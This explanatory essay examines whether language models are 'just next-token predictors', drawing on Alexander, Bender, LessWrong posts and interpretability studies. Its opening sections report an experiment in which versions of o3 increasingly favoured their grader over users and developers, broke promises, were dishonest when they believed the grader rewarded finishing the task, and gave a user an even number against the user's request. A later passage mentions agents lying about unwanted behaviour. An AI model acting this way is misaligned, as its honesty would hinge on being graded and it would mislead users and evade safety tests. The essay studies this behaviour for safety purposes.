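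| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of these documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It became mostly honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership didn't.

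A second test used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. As the run went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law. The models' behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other parties. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' summary for OpenAI's blog, also describes a user asking a late version for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

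Someone who knew only that o3 predicts tokens would have had no reason to expect this. The behaviour matters for safety because honesty that depends on being graded may disappear when nobody is grading, and because such a model would also do well on safety tests. The evidence is limited because it comes mostly from short programming tasks and one training run, and the public used different versions of o3. Højmark and colleagues also didn't check broadly whether the invented documents had changed the models in other ways. Breaking a promise about an editing tool is much less serious than taking control of anything, but it is a measured case of a model acting against what it believes its developers want.

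### Alexander on levels

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* on February 26, 2026. He had noticed that Piper's commenters saw post-training as extra layers on a machine that basically runs on prediction. His reply would work even if they were right about that. He thinks they confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does, and he sets out parallel levels for people and AI:

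| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution favours survival and reproduction | Companies design for profit |
| Learning | The brain predicts its next sensations and adjusts its connections | Training on next-token prediction adjusts the weights |
| What learning produces | A world model and ordinary reasoning | Probably a world model and something like reasoning |
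| Underlying machinery | Strange patterns of activity in neurons | Strange patterns of activity in the network |

The genome couldn't hold everything a person needs to know, such as the words of a native language or a mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, they do this largely by predicting what the senses will detect next and correcting themselves when they are wrong. Predicting what a tiger will do next requires knowing things about tigers, such as that they pounce. A child learns addition partly because it lets the child correctly predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

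People doing arithmetic still think about steps such as carrying the one, not about reproduction or their next sensation. Alexander gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, using a brain that evolution shaped for having children, to show how much a product can differ from the process that made it. By the same reasoning, a model trained to predict tokens need not contain anything that resembles the question "what is the next token?"

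### The line-break study

Alexander takes his evidence of what a model contains instead from an Anthropic study. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. This is literally next-token prediction, because a line break is a token.

The task is easy for anyone who can see the page, but the model receives only a sequence of numbers that stand for tokens, with no indication of how long each token is. In one example, lines can be about 50 characters long, and the current line has 42 characters after the words "also called". Adding "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before that word.

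The researchers found that the model keeps a running count of the characters in the line by adding up the lengths of the tokens. It stores this count as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions of the network's internal activity, and it stores the width of earlier lines in a similar way. Components called attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, then rotate one curve against the other so that they match when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this at slightly different distances from the edge, and their combined output gives a precise estimate of the space left. The model then compares that estimate with the length of the word it expects to write next.

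They altered this count to test whether the model uses it. Deleting the six dimensions seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count with the typical pattern for a different number changed whether the model broke the line. They also created a kind of optical illusion by inserting "@@", which marks the start of a section in some records of code changes. The relevant attention heads attended to these characters, and the model no longer tracked the line's length correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

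The study is strong evidence that training on prediction can produce a real calculation inside a model. But it covers one skill in one model, and Gurnee and colleagues expected a tidy mechanism because the skill is common in training text and models do it well, which is partly why they chose it. They didn't work out how the model determines line width when earlier lines vary, or how it handles words made of several tokens. Line length is also a property of the text itself, so tracking it is quite different from knowing something about the world, such as that tigers pounce. Alexander supports the claim that models have that kind of world knowledge only with an analogy, and he qualifies it with "probably".

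### Is the brain really like this?

Alexander calls predictive coding a "very close (not exact)" parallel to next-token prediction, but some of his readers thought the parallel was looser. One agreed with most of the article but pointed out that people do more than predict their next word, since they produce it, judge it before saying it, and have some motive for speaking. Children can also learn by acting, such as by pushing a cup off a table to see what happens, whereas a base model is trained on text that somebody else has already finished.

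Readers also argued about an Apple-sponsored experiment in which language models had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the solution takes more than a million moves, and one reader thought no person could do it under the same conditions. Another answered that the models had already failed at eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, even when the researchers gave them the method. Such failures show that the models were unreliable at long, tedious procedures, but not that training on prediction was the cause, and people lose their place in long procedures too.

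The levels argument needs only one clear case in which a process selects for one thing and produces a system that is occupied with something else. Evolution is such a case, so the argument doesn't depend on the comparison with predictive coding in the brain. That comparison matters more for Alexander's further claim that nothing on any level justifies saying that humans really think and AI doesn't.

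His argument also works against some of the people who worry about AI. If training on prediction doesn't make a model care about prediction, then training on reward doesn't by itself make a model care about reward, just as evolution didn't make people want as many children as possible. Neither side can infer a model's goals from its training. To learn about those goals, Højmark and colleagues had to change what the models believed and watch what they did. They found that the early version of o3 cared much less about its grader than the late one, though both came from the same run with the same kind of reward.

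## Seven claims behind the phrase, and what its defenders answer

Yudkowsky, Piper and Alexander each answered one version of the objection. The LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) argues instead that people who call language models stochastic parrots don't all mean the same thing. It separates seven claims and judges whether each is dead, ill or impossible to kill.

| Version | What it claims about language models | Verdict |
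|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only reproduce how often tokens follow one another in the training data | Dead |
| Unreasoning | Their answers may be right, but the process inside them isn't reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Training gave them surface patterns that will fail in unfamiliar cases | Ill or dead |
| Frozen-knowledge | Their weights are fixed after training, so they can't really change their beliefs | Dead |
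| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Ill |
| Social-normative | They can't answer for what they say, so they take no part in reasoning | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | They lack something that no computation can supply, such as consciousness or a soul | Unkillable |

A claim is "unkillable" if no demonstration of ability could refute it. It is "caged" if it may be valid but concerns the standing of language models in society, not what they can do.

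### One slogan, several critics

The author's main charge is that the phrase unites a "conflationary alliance", the researcher Andrew Critch's term for a group whose members agree on a word but mean different things by it. The members would give different advice and change their minds on different evidence, and a critic who loses the argument over one claim can switch to another without admitting it.

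The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, thinks reasoning needs explicit symbols, meaning variables that can stand for anything and rules that hold whatever the variables stand for. For example, a person who knows that a sister's son is a nephew can apply the rule to a family they have never heard of. Marcus grants that language models have rich internal representations but thinks they are the wrong kind for this kind of reasoning. He has also written that the brain is a biological computer, which suggests that a machine with the right parts could reason.

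Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes that line as an example of a mistake. She sees the computer as the latest in a series of metaphors for the brain, after Descartes's hydraulic machinery and the telephone wiring of the twentieth century. Combining a language model with a good symbolic reasoner wouldn't satisfy her, though it might satisfy Marcus.

This supports the claim that the critics disagree, but not the suggestion that they evade objections. Marcus has put the probability that current approaches will fail to scale to general intelligence at about 90%. Bender's position in 2026 is recognizably the one she held in 2020. The charge of changing positions fits the public debate better than it fits Marcus or Bender.

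In 2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum made an earlier list of what people are likely to conclude when they hear that a model is "just" autocomplete: that it relies on rote memory, has nothing sophisticated inside, can't produce anything unique or can't make plans. The writer thought some of these were false for at least some models, was undecided about others, and thought nobody had good reason to be confident of any of them. That list is almost entirely about ability, while the LessWrong list also includes claims about goals, accountability and souls, which could all be true of a very capable system.

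### Is a language model a Markov chain?

The Markovian claim is closest to the next-token objection. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present state. A simple one for text takes the last word or two as its state and looks up what followed them in the training data. James Gleick describes ChatGPT in similar terms in *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, where he writes that it extends the method Shannon used one letter at a time.

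The LessWrong author answers, wrongly in the formal sense, that language models are not Markovian and that even GPT-2 had internal states that no Markov process could describe. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and can process at most 1,000 tokens at a time, roughly like GPT-2. Let the 1,000-token context be the state. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, the sampling program adds one, and the oldest token drops out. The probabilities of the possible new states depend only on the old state, so this is a Markov chain. The internal states don't change this, because the model computes them from the context.

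But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4,699, while the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. A table of what follows every pair of tokens would need 2.5 billion rows, which a computer can store. A table for every run of four tokens would need more than 6 × 10^18 rows, and almost all of them would be empty because no training text is long enough to fill them. A language model has to give sensible probabilities in contexts that nobody has written, so it can't be looking up how often each one occurred.

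Calling the model a Markov chain therefore settles very little. Any computer with a fixed amount of memory and a source of random numbers is a Markov chain in the same sense, whatever program it runs. The important question is how the model gets from a context to its probabilities. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked this out completely for one small network. They trained it to add numbers that wrap around to zero at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock. It first memorized its examples and failed on new ones, but much later it got nearly all new ones right. By then it was converting the numbers into rotations around a circle.

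One commenter thought the LessWrong author had also misread the 2021 paper. Bender and her co-authors describe big steps from frequency-based models to the newer networks, so they knew the difference. In the commenter's reading, they claim only that a language model predicts how likely a token is, given its context. The commenter accepts this for base models and rejects it for models that have been through post-training. That is a fairer account of the paper, although its word "haphazardly" still suggests something cruder. So does "souped-up autocomplete", a phrase that the LessWrong author quotes from *The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and Hanna. (Alex Hanna is a sociologist.)

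### Form, meaning and grounding

The same commenter pointed out that the list of seven omits grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. The omission is serious because Bender's argument depends on grounding.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, between the expressions of a language (E) and communicative intents (I), which are what speakers use the expressions to get across. Intents are about something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on expressions has too little information to do this.

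In Bender and Koller's octopus story, one of the islanders invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building it. The octopus has never come across rope or coconuts, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which had followed similar messages before. In another example, developers train a model on all the valid Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does, and then ask it to run one. Bender and Koller agree that this test seems unfair, but say that is their point, because the training data leave out what the model would need. They also cite research in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart by interacting with a Mandarin speaker, but not by watching Mandarin television.

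In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges replies that the argument no longer applies to the systems people use. Every major model since GPT-4 has trained on images or other data as well as text. Bender and Koller themselves accept that a system could learn meaning from text paired with photographs, and that the tests programmers write for their code would give it partial grounding in Java. Reinforcement learning on programs that pass or fail tests provides that grounding on a huge scale.

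This reply is strong because it uses the defenders' own criterion. Gyges goes too far in concluding that current models must therefore have access to meaning. Bender and Koller say only that a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the added data represent what speakers intend, and a passed test represents very little of that intent. Still, an argument about systems trained purely on text can't show that today's assistants and agents lack understanding.

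There is also evidence that a model can learn more from text alone than Bender and Koller supposed. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it the board. Inside the model they found a representation of the board, which the training data had described only indirectly. When they altered this representation, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Othello is a small world with fixed rules, however, so the result is limited evidence that a model could learn about ropes and bears from text.

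Gyges cites a broader finding by Huh and colleagues (2024) that networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images come to represent things in similar ways, and that the similarity increases as the networks get larger. Bender and Koller partly anticipated this. They accept that networks learn which meanings are similar, but call that a weak reflection of meaning itself.

Gyges also objects that the argument is circular, because it defines meaning as something outside language and then observes that text is language. This isn't quite right, because the definition leaves open whether a learner could infer what lies outside language from enough text, and the Othello model suggests that it sometimes can. But the definition does protect the conclusion from some kinds of evidence. Bender and Koller imagine a system trained on text alone, with no translated examples, that learns to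 translate as well as one trained on such examples. They suggest this might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender can say the same of any task, but each time, a lack of understanding rules out fewer abilities.

### Old predictions of failure

Some of the older claims were specific enough to check. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI described the same year, could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few examples.

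In 2021, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith wrote that neural networks couldn't make the inferences needed to interpret sentences in context. Their example was "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", where "it" refers to the mouse. Changing "slow" to "quick" makes "it" refer to the cat. By early 2023, ChatGPT could explain both sentences, though it still failed on a slightly harder version.

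The optimization-artifact claim has better evidence than these failed predictions suggest. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then wrote that the tower stood across from St. Peter's Basilica. But the edit may not have changed the model's concept of the tower. When someone asked about a famous tower in Rome without naming it, the model didn't seem to connect the description to the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower had moved would make the connection in both directions.

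Marcus also complains about reliability, saying that developers still have no principled solution to the problems he has raised and merely add more data and hope. OpenAI's mathematics results of 2026 count against the idea that language models fail whenever they face unfamiliar problems. Marcus could reply that a computer checked those proofs in a formal language, which is the kind of symbolic machinery he recommends. That reply would defend his theory of reasoning, but it would give no reason to expect a language model combined with such machinery to be weak.

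Bender goes further in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, a report on a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. She says that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compares the model to a Magic 8 Ball. She has a point if she means that training a base model rewards plausible text and not truth. But her statement can't be correct as a claim about how often models are right. Someone guessing at random on 100 four-option questions has less than one chance in 10^40 of getting 90 right. Her statement also doesn't fit models that developers have trained by rewarding correct answers.

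Her older point, that readers imagine the mind they sense behind a text, is more persuasive. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Her point explains why fluent conversation is poor evidence of understanding, but it doesn't explain a proof that passes a mechanical check, because the check doesn't depend on a reader's impression.

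The claim that a model's knowledge is frozen has held up worst of the empirical claims. A model with fixed weights can still use what it reads in its context, and an agent can keep notes in files and consult them later. The LessWrong author adds that newer methods remove the limitation, but a commenter thought the dissertation cited for this was mainly about something else and suggested better examples. For safety, it matters little whether taking in information without changing the weights counts as revising a belief, because an agent that reads that a password has been changed can act on it either way.

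### Accountability and goals

Some philosophers hold that reasoning is partly a social practice, in which people give one another reasons and answer for them. A language model can't be held to a promise or lose its reputation, so on this view it doesn't reason, however good its arguments are. The LessWrong author replies that this is a decision by society about whom to treat as a reasoner. Even if the defenders are right, their claim gives no reason to worry less about AI. Bender herself objects to letting machines make decisions about people because it takes those decisions away from anyone who is accountable.

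Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, defends the phrase in a 2026 blog post, *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. She applies it to language models, not to the larger AI systems built around them. She says the phrase was meant to name the logical error of associating fluent language with intelligence and concluding that whatever produces it is intelligent.

The LessWrong author agrees that people humanize AI too readily but doubts that this was the original argument. Pointing out a bad argument for intelligence doesn't show that intelligence is absent. Mitchell doesn't treat the phrase as reassurance. In a 2025 paper, she and her co-authors advised against fully autonomous agents on safety grounds.

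The teleological claim bears most directly on danger. The LessWrong author argues that the claim is failing empirically, citing research in which agents persisted in unwanted behaviour and lied about it. The o3 experiment is clearer evidence, since changing what the model believed about its grader changed what it did. A system without genuine wants can still be dangerous, as a heat-seeking missile is when it turns to follow an aircraft. Defenders can always reply that a model's goals aren't genuine, but that wouldn't show the model is safe.

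### Risk without language models

Bender and Hanna reject talk of AI catastrophe for another reason. They describe a forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, asked attendees for their p(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna say these numbers come from fantasy and let powerful people see themselves as heroes while ignoring present victims. One victim was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her because a facial recognition system had matched her to a car thief. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, John Horgan reports Bender and Hanna's view that doom scenarios are an especially clever type of hype.

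Such a wide range suggests that there is no agreed way to calculate the number, but it isn't evidence that the number is low. Gyges also argues that dismissing the technology makes its present harms harder to oppose, because many of those harms arise when the technology works. For example, the Chinese government uses language models in minority languages for surveillance.

Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a more philosophical case for calm, having long considered AI the greatest threat to humanity before reading the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch sees a person as a universal explainer, who can create explanations that no past data contained. The writer says that language models only remix their data, and compares the hope that scaling will turn them into minds to the old belief that maggots arise from meat. In the writer's view, a real artificial mind would need a breakthrough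 in philosophy. It would also be a person, probably more moral than we are, since moral progress comes from better explanations.

This writer would have to say what a model could produce that would count as a new explanation, now that AI has proved theorems whose proofs were in no dataset. They would also have to show that taking control away from people requires that kind of creativity, when persuasion, planning and hacking might be enough. And they rely on Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge, because anyone who could predict an idea in full would already have it. If that argument holds, it rules out all confident forecasts about when a breakthrough will come, including the forecast that it is far away.

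A LessWrong post, written when ChatGPT and Bing Chat were the obvious examples, accepts much of this picture of language models but draws a darker conclusion. Its author thinks that language models of any size won't end the world, because nothing in them secretly plans towards real-world outcomes. The original fears were about systems that do plan this way, as people do. The author believes that the lack of such planning also keeps language models from making great discoveries on their own, and that AI companies are trying to overcome it. A developer who has learned that language models are safe might make what looks like a small design change and keep believing they are safe after that stops being true.

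On this argument, the next-token objection could be right about every existing model and still not apply to the next kind. But the author has to show that a more capable system would plan in secret, and the only known examples of such systems are people. One commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research while doing its serious planning in written language, which developers might be able to read. Another thought the chance was much higher.

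The author also has to show that language models become highly capable and dangerous at the same point. The post predicts that they won't do "anything really interesting", but they have since helped settle open problems in mathematics. Either they have passed that point and are dangerous by the post's own argument, or a model can be highly capable without planning in secret. The author could answer that solving a known problem is a lesser achievement than founding a new field, but would then need to say which achievement marks the point where the danger begins.
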